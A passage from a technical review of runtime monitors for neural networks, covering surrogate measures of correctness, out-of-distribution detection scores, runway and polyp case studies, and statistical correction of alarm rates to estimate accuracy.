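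"Expressive" could also mean that the surrogate *rises with the severity* of the failure. A surrogate that is 1 for every failure and 0 for every success separates the two perfectly, but it does not distinguish an outline that is slightly off from one that misses the polyp entirely. To measure how well a surrogate tracks severity, the engineer ranks the failures by surrogate value and by size of error, for instance one minus the intersection over union, and computes the correlation between the two rankings.

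The group seems to have moved towards this interpretation. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) criticise yes-or-no shift detection for its lack of "granularity and expressivity" and try to predict the network's loss instead. They fitted a simple statistical model to artificially altered images and tested it on real shifts. On polyp images, its predictions were equivalent to estimating the intersection over union with an average error of 0.03.

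A surrogate can track severity closely in one hospital but not in another. Suppose most errors with one endoscope come from blurred frames. A measure of blur would track those errors well, but it would be nearly useless for another endoscope whose images are sharp and which the network misreads because of the lighting. A third interpretation is therefore that the relation between surrogate and severity *holds under new conditions*. To test this, engineers choose the surrogate and its settings using data from some hospitals, repeat the tests of separation and severity on each of the others, and judge the surrogate by its worst result.

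An average can hide large differences between datasets. In the follow-up study, the encoding distance detected shifts with a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on wildlife-camera images, but only 0.54 on Office-Home, a collection that includes product images, art and clip art. Using the largest softmax output gave a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, and 0.52 on Office-Home. These figures are for detecting shifts, but error detection could vary just as much, and engineers can only find out by testing the surrogate under each condition.

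The fourth interpretation is that the surrogate *covers every listed threat*. Missing entries in a patient's record probably make diagnosis harder in any hospital, so a count of them could work well under new conditions. But the count stays the same when a clinician asks a leading question. An engineer can test coverage by collecting, for each threat, cases in which it made the system fail, and measuring the share of them that the monitor flags. The lowest share matters most. A single surrogate will rarely do well on every threat, so engineers usually have to combine several. But an alarm triggered by any of ten monitors might cover every threat and still separate failures from successes poorly, for example if it also goes off for 40% of the sound cases.

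All four tests should include inputs that are difficult for the network, because a monitor can share the network's weaknesses. If the monitor uses the network's own encodings, an image that the network encodes badly may produce both a wrong answer and a distance that wrongly suggests the answer is reliable.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. It can take years to find out whether a drug prolongs life, so a trial may measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. Researchers call this a *surrogate endpoint*.

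The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with placebo, even though they improved a surrogate that correlated with death.

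In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need beyond correlation. He wrote, as *Informed decision‐making* quotes him, that it should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his criteria as four conditions on a treatment *Z*, a surrogate *S* and a true outcome *T*. The treatment must affect *T*. It must also affect *S*, and *T* must depend on *S*. Finally, for patients with the same value of *S*, the treatment must make no further difference to *T*:

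P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

This last condition means that *S* accounts for the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. The CAST drugs did not meet it, because they suppressed the irregular beats but must have harmed the patients in some other way.

The criteria are difficult to apply. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examines whether relapses of multiple sclerosis in the first year can stand in for worsening disability at two years. In its version of the last condition, the drug's effect on disability must become statistically insignificant after adjusting for relapses. But an effect can be insignificant simply because a trial has few patients. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The guidance *Reporting of surrogate endpoints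 in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

They are still useful as a concept for monitoring. Let *F* be a failure of the network, and let *Z* be the hospital it is used in rather than a treatment. The last condition becomes

P(*F* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*F* | *S*)

Cases with the same surrogate value should fail equally often in every hospital. Engineers can check this by grouping labelled cases by surrogate value and comparing failure rates across hospitals within each group.

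Results from the follow-up study allow a rough version of this check, using a surrogate with only two values, "familiar" and "shifted". On NICO++, the network failed on between 73% and 76% of the images in each of five unfamiliar settings, so once an engineer knows that an image is shifted, knowing its setting adds almost nothing to a prediction of failure. On the three unfamiliar polyp collections, the network failed on 26%, 29% and 67% of images, so the risk for a "shifted" image depends heavily on which collection it comes from. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues rely on this condition when they estimate a network's accuracy, because they assume that the network is about equally accurate on all shifted data, and they report larger errors for the collections where this is untrue.

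*Z* can also be a change to the network itself. The *SPIRIT-Surrogate* guidance describes an approach that requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. An encoding distance doesn't meet this requirement because it depends only on the layers that produce the encoding. If engineers retrain just the last layer, which turns the encoding into an answer, the network's errors change but every distance stays the same. A monitor based on the distance would not detect even a large increase in errors caused by such an update.

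### What the number measures

Social scientists also ask whether a stand-in measures what its name suggests. A *construct* is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and a measure has *construct validity* to the extent that there is evidence that it captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach applied this idea to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), and some of the checks they describe resemble the tests of expressiveness. *Content validity*, for example, concerns whether a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct, much as a surrogate should cover every threat. *Discriminant validity*, which the tests of expressiveness do not include, requires that a measure does not simply follow some other quantity.

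A shift detector measures *inductive support*, which is roughly the degree to which a network can interpret the properties of its input. UiT's *Thesis Defense* (2026), which announces the defence of Torpmann-Hagen's doctoral thesis in Norway, describes the thesis as treating inductive support as "a noisy surrogate for correctness".

A detector can therefore fail for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that it measures support poorly. For instance, its score might mostly reflect how bright an image is. An engineer can test this by brightening images slightly. If the network's answers stay the same but the detector's score jumps, the score is tracking brightness, and the engineer should look for a better detector.

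Support can also be high when the answer is wrong. In their follow-up, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention an earlier study of a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to associate the disease with hospital-specific watermarks on the images. If a healthy patient's image had a familiar watermark, the network would probably diagnose pneumonia. Even a perfect measure of support would give that image a high score, because the watermark is a property the network has learned to interpret. A better detector wouldn't help, so the engineer would have to retrain the network or monitor something else.

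### Are monitors easier to test?

Engineers use monitors partly because they cannot test a network on every input it might receive, but a monitor is also software and needs testing. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that a monitor is generally easier to test than a network because engineers can test it separately from the rest of the system, its output is either yes or no, and it works with a surrogate instead of the requirement. They suggest that, for a correctness monitor, it may be enough to alter some images artificially and check that the monitor flags them as out of distribution.

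This test is easy to run because the engineer already knows which images are altered and doesn't need a clinician to label anything. Without those labels, though, it can't measure whether the network's answers are right. A monitor that flags frames with a green tint would get a perfect score on a mixture of normal and artificially tinted frames, even if the network outlined polyps just as well in the tinted ones. The test shows that the monitor computes its surrogate well and notices the change the engineer made, but not that the surrogate tracks the requirement.

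To judge whether a surrogate is good enough, somebody has to label real cases from conditions like those in use, find the network's failures among them and compare these with the surrogate. This takes more labels for a better network because it fails less often. Suppose a hospital labels 200 cases and the network fails on 10% of them. If the monitor flags 16 of these 20 failures, its estimated true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If the network failed on only 2% of cases, the hospital would need about 1,000 labelled cases to get an equally rough estimate.

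Artificial images can still reduce the work. In the study of loss prediction, the group used them to fit the predictor and then checked it against labelled images from real shifts, so the final test did involve the quality of the network's answers. In the follow-up, they propose adding noise to images when no labelled data from a real shift are available. They acknowledge that the estimates will be accurate only if the network does about as well on the calibration data as it will on shifted data in use. Adding noise may not achieve this, and engineers can't tell without labels from the real conditions.

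For many properties, there isn't even an easy way to test the surrogate. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues say that test cases are fairly simple to generate for distribution shift and adversarial attacks, but harder for other properties. Testing a monitor of explanation quality requires end users to judge explanations, which takes time and labour. A fairness monitor has to be tested on representative examples of the different ways a system can be unfair.

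They therefore call for datasets that come with two versions of a network, one that satisfies a requirement and one that violates it. Such datasets would improve on artificially altered images because the requirement itself would determine what the monitor should flag. If a surrogate had the same values for both networks, engineers could rule it out. If the values differed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the surrogate might reflect a difference between the networks that is unrelated to the requirement. Engineers would need several pairs, each with a different cause for the violation, before they could trust the result.

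## Correctness of a single prediction

To warn about a wrong answer in time, a monitor has to judge each prediction as the network makes it, without a label. It usually relies on a *score*, a single number computed from the input or from the network's response to it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues chose six scores for their follow-up study to cover the main approaches in the field:

| Score | Formula | Sign of trouble |
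|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max *p*ₖ | Low |
| Entropy, *H* | −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ | High |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(*z*ₖ) | High |
| Gradient norm | ‖∇*H*‖ | Usually high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | min ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*ᵢ)‖ | High |
| Likelihood under a generative model | −log *q*(*x*) | High |

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*, and *p*ₖ is the corresponding softmax output. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, *e*(*x*) is the encoding of the input, the *x*ᵢ are the training images, and *q*(*x*) is the density of the input under a generative model.

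Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and frogs, and its raw scores for one photograph are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. The maximum softmax probability is 20.09/23.80, or 0.84, and the energy is −log 23.80, or −3.17. A second photograph has raw scores of 6, 4 and 3. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so its maximum is still 0.84, but the energy drops to −6.17. The energy score is useful only if familiar images tend to produce larger raw scores overall.

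Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log 3, about 1.10, when the three classes share it equally. Both photographs have an entropy of 0.52.

The gradient norm measures how much the entropy would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. If one class dominates, the softmax outputs barely change and the norm is close to zero. The norm is also zero when all classes are equally likely, because the entropy is then at its maximum, where its slope is zero. A very low norm can therefore come from either the easiest images or the most confusing ones.

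The last two scores compare the input with the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance is the encoding distance used in the polyp example. For the likelihood score, engineers train a separate network, the generative model, to estimate how probable an image is among the training images. The likelihood score doesn't depend on the classifier, so two classifiers that make different mistakes get the same score on the same image.

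Some scores also depend on what the network's outputs mean. *CURE-OOD* (2026) is a benchmark for survival prediction, where a network estimates a patient's risk in each of several time intervals. A large raw output means high risk, not high confidence. Under one typical change in data acquisition, the raw outputs rose, so an energy-based monitor would have scored the unfamiliar cases as more familiar.

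### Three targets

None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so engineers have to find out what a suspicious value indicates. Researchers have tested monitors against three targets and often use the same name for two of them.

One is the *operational design domain*, the conditions engineers design a system to operate in. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network's domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. A monitor can check the distance and angle with navigation sensors, without using the image.

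An input is *out of distribution* if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. It is *out of model scope* if the network gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network *f* as

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer. A perfect correctness monitor would accept the inputs in *D*_f and reject all others.

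A foggy approach is outside the domain even if the network finds the runway. A clear approach to a desert airport may meet every condition of the domain but look unlike anything in the training data. On an ordinary approach to an ordinary airport, the network may still draw its box in the wrong place, which violates only the model scope. If engineers replace the network, the model scope changes, but the domain and the training distribution can stay the same.

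Dario and colleagues also classify monitors by the data they use. They call a monitor that uses only the input an "out-of-distribution monitor", and one that uses the network's internal values or outputs a "model-scope monitor". By these definitions, five of the six "out-of-distribution detectors" in the table above are model-scope monitors, and only the generative model is an out-of-distribution monitor.

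### Where "out of distribution" begins

Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured a network's accuracy on them. At brightness factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, accuracy was 0.937, 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. Factor 1 appears to leave the images unaltered. Accuracy falls at each step, but these figures don't show where the images stop belonging to the training distribution. If factor 2 counts as a shift, a perfect shift detector has to reject all the images at that brightness, even though the network classifies about 80% of them correctly.

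The cost is easy to calculate. Take 1,000 images at factor 1 and 1,000 at factor 2. The network makes 63 errors on the first group and 196 on the second. A perfect shift detector flags the whole second group, so it catches 196 of the 259 errors, and 196 of its 1,000 alarms are errors. The same calculation for stronger brightening gives:

| Factor of the shifted half | Errors caught | Alarms that are errors |
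|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% |

At factor 2, the detector also rejects 804 of the 1,741 correct predictions. Its balanced accuracy is 1 for detecting shift and about 0.65 for detecting errors.

The boundary is no clearer for unaltered images. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in distribution. Guérin and colleagues suggest one unambiguous definition, under which a *set* of images is out of distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This is useful for tracking accuracy over many inputs, but it can't be used to decide whether a single image is out of distribution.

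### An experiment with a perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues ran a larger test that covered more kinds of shift than brightness. They used three image collections: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine shifted sets. Three contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested the 27 pairings with two network architectures, which gave 54 scenarios.

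They first simulated a perfect shift detector, which was possible because they knew which images were shifted, and measured its recall and precision at flagging the network's errors. For novel classes, precision was always 1: every image the detector flagged was misclassified, because the correct class was not among the network's possible outputs. The median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these scenarios the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. For altered images and attacks, recall was lower still, and precision was considerably lower than for novel classes.

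The recall for novel classes depends on how common such images are, so it would be much lower in most real settings. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images, as in the brightness example. If half of all images belong to novel classes, a perfect detector of novel classes catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 100 does, the other 99 produce about 6.2 errors, and the detector catches 1 of about 7.2 errors, or 14%.

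In a second test they compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, to see whether the monitor that is best at detecting shift is also best at detecting errors. Four used the network's outputs: maximum softmax probability, energy, and each of these combined with ReAct, which caps unusually large internal values. The other two used encodings. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an encoding is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training encodings spread in each direction. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training encodings and flags anything outside them.

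The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious monitor when judged on errors, with the highest recall, but not when judged on shift. ReAct's benefit was also easiest to see on errors. An engineer who relied on shift-detection results could therefore pick the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues set each monitor's threshold, where it needed one, to best balance precision and recall, so the study doesn't show how the monitors perform when engineers must choose thresholds in advance.

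They also found an easy improvement, which is to leave misclassified training images out when fitting the monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted on all 50,000 learns to accept images like those 127. With this change, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

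### The best detector changes with the data

Even engineers who only want to detect shift can't rely on one score. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of their six detectors on five datasets. Four were mentioned earlier, and the fifth, Office-31, contains photographs sorted by camera type.

| Collection | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy | Gradient norm | Nearest-neighbour distance | Likelihood |
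|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.53 | **0.89** | 0.57 |
| NICO++ | **0.90** | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Office-31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.88 | **0.89** |
| Office-Home | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | **0.61** | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Polyps | – | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | **0.75** | 0.55 |

Each of four detectors ranks first on at least one collection. The likelihood score is best on Office-31 and close to chance on every other collection. No detector exceeds 0.61 on Office-Home.

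On two of the collections, detecting shift is largely a different task from catching errors. The network for Office-31 was wrong on 61% of the *familiar* test images and the one for Office-Home on 60%, and a perfect shift detector would accept all of those images.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that better detectors exist and that they kept their selection simple. A newer benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), compared more scores and found that their rankings are also unstable, changing with the dataset, the architecture and the training method. It also claims that these changes are regular, and that geometric properties of a network's encodings can predict a shortlist of competitive detectors for it without any shifted data. If this holds up, engineers could at least avoid relying on rankings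 measured on other networks.

A detector's behaviour also depends partly on which training images happened to be available. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, redrew the reference images many times at random and recorded how much each input's score moved. For the distance-based detector they analysed, the movement is roughly *σ*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of reference images in the class nearest to the input and *σ* is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. In a collection of skin-lesion images, the rarest class had 80 reference images and the most common had 4,693. If both classes had the same spread, scores for inputs nearest the rarest class would move nearly eight times as much. This instability is a third kind of uncertainty, separate from the chance of an error and the unfamiliarity of the input, so a detector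 with stable scores can still be wrong.

### What the scores respond to

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better formulas won't make out-of-distribution detectors reliable, because their scores measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Scores based on the network's outputs measure whether it is unsure which of its classes to choose, and scores based on its encodings measure whether an input's encoding is far from those seen in training.

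For example, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it encoded them alike. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. AUROC is the probability *A* that a randomly chosen case of the kind to be detected has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. In another test, they used 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the networks' outputs, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of the shifted images on average.

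The problem shrinks slowly as networks get larger. For the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on internet images, a classifier had an error of over 5% on a difficult collection, even when trained on labelled examples of both familiar and shifted encodings.

A generative model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, even though it estimates directly how probable an input is. Li and colleagues give a small counterexample in which familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and shifted inputs come from one with mean 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the familiar distribution exactly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be a shifted input. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far below zero detects shifted inputs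 better, with an AUROC of about 0.92, because it ranks inputs from low to high, which is the best possible order in this example.

These criticisms concern the detection of shift, and some matter less for correctness. Li and colleagues found that familiar photographs showing several objects made the networks uncertain, and they count this as a failure because the photographs are in distribution. An alarm on such a photograph may be reasonable for a correctness monitor, because a photograph with several plausible labels is easy to get wrong. A dog that the network confidently calls a cat is a problem for both shift detection and correctness monitoring.

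A score is also a poor guide to how dangerous an input is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared scores for several kinds of shifted images, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors separated shifted from familiar images well, but the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily. The detectors scored images altered by an adversarial attack as more familiar than pictures of butterflies. A system with no class for butterflies also misclassifies the butterfly pictures, but only the attack was designed to cause errors.

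### Confidence is hard to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2017. It is still hard to improve on for the narrower task of telling right predictions from wrong ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect distribution shift did worse at detecting failures.

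An alternative is to alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with six mild alterations, including a small rotation, blur and noise. Over 201 evaluations, in every family of networks, the consistency score was worse than the maximum softmax probability at detecting errors on clean images. In one family, whose layers they kept fixed, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

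They explain this with the *margin*, the gap between the two largest raw scores. In the example with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the margin is 2. For the answer to change from cat to dog, the alteration has to close that gap. The smallest change that does so lowers the cat score by 1 and raises the dog score by 1, and the length of this change is √(1² + 1²) = √2. In general, an alteration that moves the raw scores by a vector Δ can change the answer only if

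margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The network's ordinary output already contains the margin, so testing for consistency adds information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. On clean images, the size of the movement barely distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with similar margins (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

Consistency was more useful when the network's confidence was misleading. Under one standard attack, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. The 0.37 is below 0.5 because the network was usually more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Consistency also helped with noisy photographs, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift missing from the training data.

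A stable prediction can be wrong, and Kalita and Singh found many such predictions on a set of retinal scans. They also derived a guarantee that a prediction will rarely change under the six alterations. It held in all 84 of their runs, but it doesn't cover whether the prediction is correct.

### Three monitors on one runway

Dario and colleagues built one simple monitor for each of the three targets and judged all three on errors. The first checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the operating conditions. The second measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged values that were rare in training. The third drew boxes around the network's raw scores for correct detections and flagged scores outside them.

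The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected (share of all images) | Correct predictions rejected (share of all images) | Alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
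| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they remove about half of the errors. If a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of its alarms would flag actual errors. The last column, which follows from their figures, shows that the first two monitors hardly did better than this, and only the model-scope monitor clearly did. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and removed 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

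They then damaged the images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness, and the ranking reversed. Under the mildest noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images. The image-property monitor caught every error, while the model-scope monitor caught 12%. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Only 36% of its alarms were for actual errors, compared with the 82% expected from random alarms. It probably failed because it relies on the network's detections, which give it little to examine when the network misses the runway altogether.

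The image-property monitor succeeded by rejecting nearly every image. Under the mildest noise it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right about two thirds of them. Under moderate frosted blur, however, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable if a pilot can take over for a few minutes, but less so at an airport where fog lasts for days.

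### The case for detecting shift

The runway results support one argument for detecting shift, that a monitor using only the input does not share the network's weaknesses. Noise that disrupts the network's internal values can also disrupt a monitor that relies on them, but a simple measurement of the image still shows that something is unusual.

Another argument for shift detection is that engineers can fit the detector on the training data alone, without examples of failure. But this is not unique to shift detection, because Guérin and colleagues fitted all their monitors without examples of failure and could still evaluate them on errors. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a robotics paper, also points out that developers can often collect failures during training and use them to improve the monitor.

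The argument from novel classes is stronger. If a network trained only to classify cats, dogs and frogs receives a picture of a horse, every answer it can give is wrong, so a detector that flags the horse as new does not raise a false alarm. A monitor tuned on past errors may have had no such case in its tuning data. However, Li and colleagues showed with cats and dogs that a network's encodings may not reveal that a class is new.

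For these reasons, it makes sense to keep a shift detector as one component but judge it by how well it detects the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues recommend that researchers include shifted images in their test sets but count the network's mistakes.

### Checking for the features a task needs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring whether a network has detected the things in an image that its task requires, rather than unfamiliarity or confidence. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. They decomposed its internal values into 512 recurring patterns, called *atoms*, so that a combination of a few atoms approximates the network's encoding of each small patch of an image.

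The runway images came from two simulators and two satellite services, which differ in visual style. An atom counted as "contentful" if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and "stylistic" if its activity varied more than that of the median atom. Among the atoms inspected, the contentful ones responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering artefacts. The part of the network that computes the corner positions placed about 82% of its weight on contentful atoms.

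The monitor then adds up evidence that a runway is present:

*P*(in scope) = *s*(*b* + Σ *β*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ is 1 if atom *j* is active and 0 otherwise, and *s* is a function that converts any number into a probability. The weights *β*ⱼ cannot be negative and *b* cannot be positive, so the monitor rejects an image unless enough of the right atoms are active. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the 512 atoms. Unlike a distance or a softmax value, it also lets an engineer look up which atoms were missing when it raised an alarm.

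The test, however, was whether the image contained the runway at all. Valentin and colleagues made the negative examples by cropping images so that all four corners lay outside the frame. They call these images "out of model scope", using the term for missing features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it for wrong answers. The difference matters for landing because an image can contain every marking and edge the network needs, and the network's corner estimates can still be three pixels off. An error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

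Their own results give a reason for caution. They trained a second network from scratch, and its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. It placed 80% of its weight on contentful atoms, almost the same share as the better network, so this measure did not distinguish them. The runtime monitor may be better at predicting errors on individual images, but testing this would require comparing its output with the size of the network's errors on images that contain a runway.

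## Accuracy over a stream of unlabelled data

A monitor that is wrong about many individual predictions can still help engineers estimate how often a network is right over a week or a month. If they know how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses real errors, they can correct the total number of alarms for both, even though they can't tell which alarms were false.

### From alarms to the share of shifted images

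Suppose a detector checks every image from a set of wildlife cameras for distribution shift. Let *t* be the share of images it flags and *p* the share that really are shifted. The flagged images include shifted ones that the detector catches and familiar ones that it flags by mistake, so

*t* = TPR · *p* + (1 − TNR) · (1 − *p*),

where TPR and TNR are the detector's true positive and true negative rates. Solving for *p* gives

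*p* = (*t* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The numerator subtracts the alarms the detector would raise if no image were shifted. The denominator is the detector's alarm rate on shifted images minus its alarm rate on familiar ones.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to work out how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

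If the detector flags 30% of the images and has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.88, the estimate of *p* is about 0.23. The detector would flag 12% of the images even if nothing had shifted, so the numerator is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. The denominator is 0.90 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.78. The TPR and TNR here are illustrative, but their average of 0.89 is the balanced accuracy of the best detector that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested on wildlife-camera images.

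### From the share of shifted images to accuracy

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues combine *p* with two accuracies that engineers measure in advance, one on familiar data and one on shifted data. They arrange these numbers in an *event tree*, a diagram that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace an event to its possible consequences. The tree first splits inputs into familiar and shifted, then splits each group into right and wrong predictions. Multiplying the probabilities along each path that ends in a right prediction, and adding the results, gives

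accuracy = (1 − *p*) · *a*_familiar + *p* · *a*_shifted.

On the wildlife images, the network's accuracy was 0.87 on familiar validation data and 0.31 on shifted data. With *p* = 0.23, the estimated accuracy is 0.77 × 0.87 + 0.23 × 0.31, or about 0.74. Ordinary validation alone would give 0.87, and using the raw alarm rate of 0.30 in place of *p* would give 0.70, which is too low.

A larger version of the tree adds the detector's output, for systems in which an alarm triggers a fallback. In the example, the detector accepts 70% of the images, and only about 3% of the accepted images are shifted. The network is right on about 85% of the accepted images if, within both the shifted and the unshifted images, it is equally accurate on those the detector accepts and those it flags. That condition may not hold, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measure the accuracy separately for accepted and flagged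 images. Engineers can also assign costs to the outcomes, as the group did for polyps.

The calculation treats the stream as a mixture of familiar data and the shifted data used for calibration, in unknown proportions. If *p* is between 0 and 1, the estimate for the wildlife network lies between 0.31 and 0.87. If heavy snow reduced the true accuracy to 0.10, the tree could not give that estimate.

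### When the correction becomes unstable

A detector that guesses at random flags the same share of shifted and familiar images. TPR + TNR is then 1, the denominator is zero, and the alarm rate contains no information about *p*. When TPR + TNR is only slightly above 1, the denominator is tiny, so small fluctuations in *t* cause large errors in *p*. The table below gives the typical error (one standard deviation) for a window of 100 independent images when the true *p* is 0.23 and the engineer knows both rates exactly. The last column uses the accuracies from the wildlife example.

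| TPR | TNR | Typical error in *p* | Typical error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

With 10,000 images, these errors would be ten times smaller. But a long window reacts slowly, because it averages today's conditions with last month's. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a short window if the system has to stop as soon as the risk becomes too high, and a long one for judging whether the system is worth using at all.

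If the true TNR is 0.02 lower than the engineer believes, the estimate of *p* will be about 0.02 too high with the best detector in the table and about 0.15 too high with the worst. Using a longer window of images does not reduce this error.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both kinds of uncertainty when it uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new values for the classifier's two error rates, and takes a 95% interval from the results. It also sets negative estimates to zero. These arise when the alarm rate is below 1 − TNR, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

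In the extreme case, a monitor raises no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of automated agents handling transactions. The model flagged nothing in one batch, where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With *t* at zero, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, so it accounts for none of these defects.

In other tests, the same checker had caught about one in five kinds of defect. If it had caught each defect with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, it would have missed all 23 only about 0.6% of the time. Its true positive rate on this batch was therefore probably lower than the measured rate. The correction assumes that both rates stay the same in use, so anyone who uses it runs this risk. A shift detector's true positive rate depends on the kind of shift, so a detector calibrated on blurred images may miss a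 change of camera.

### Five simulated streams

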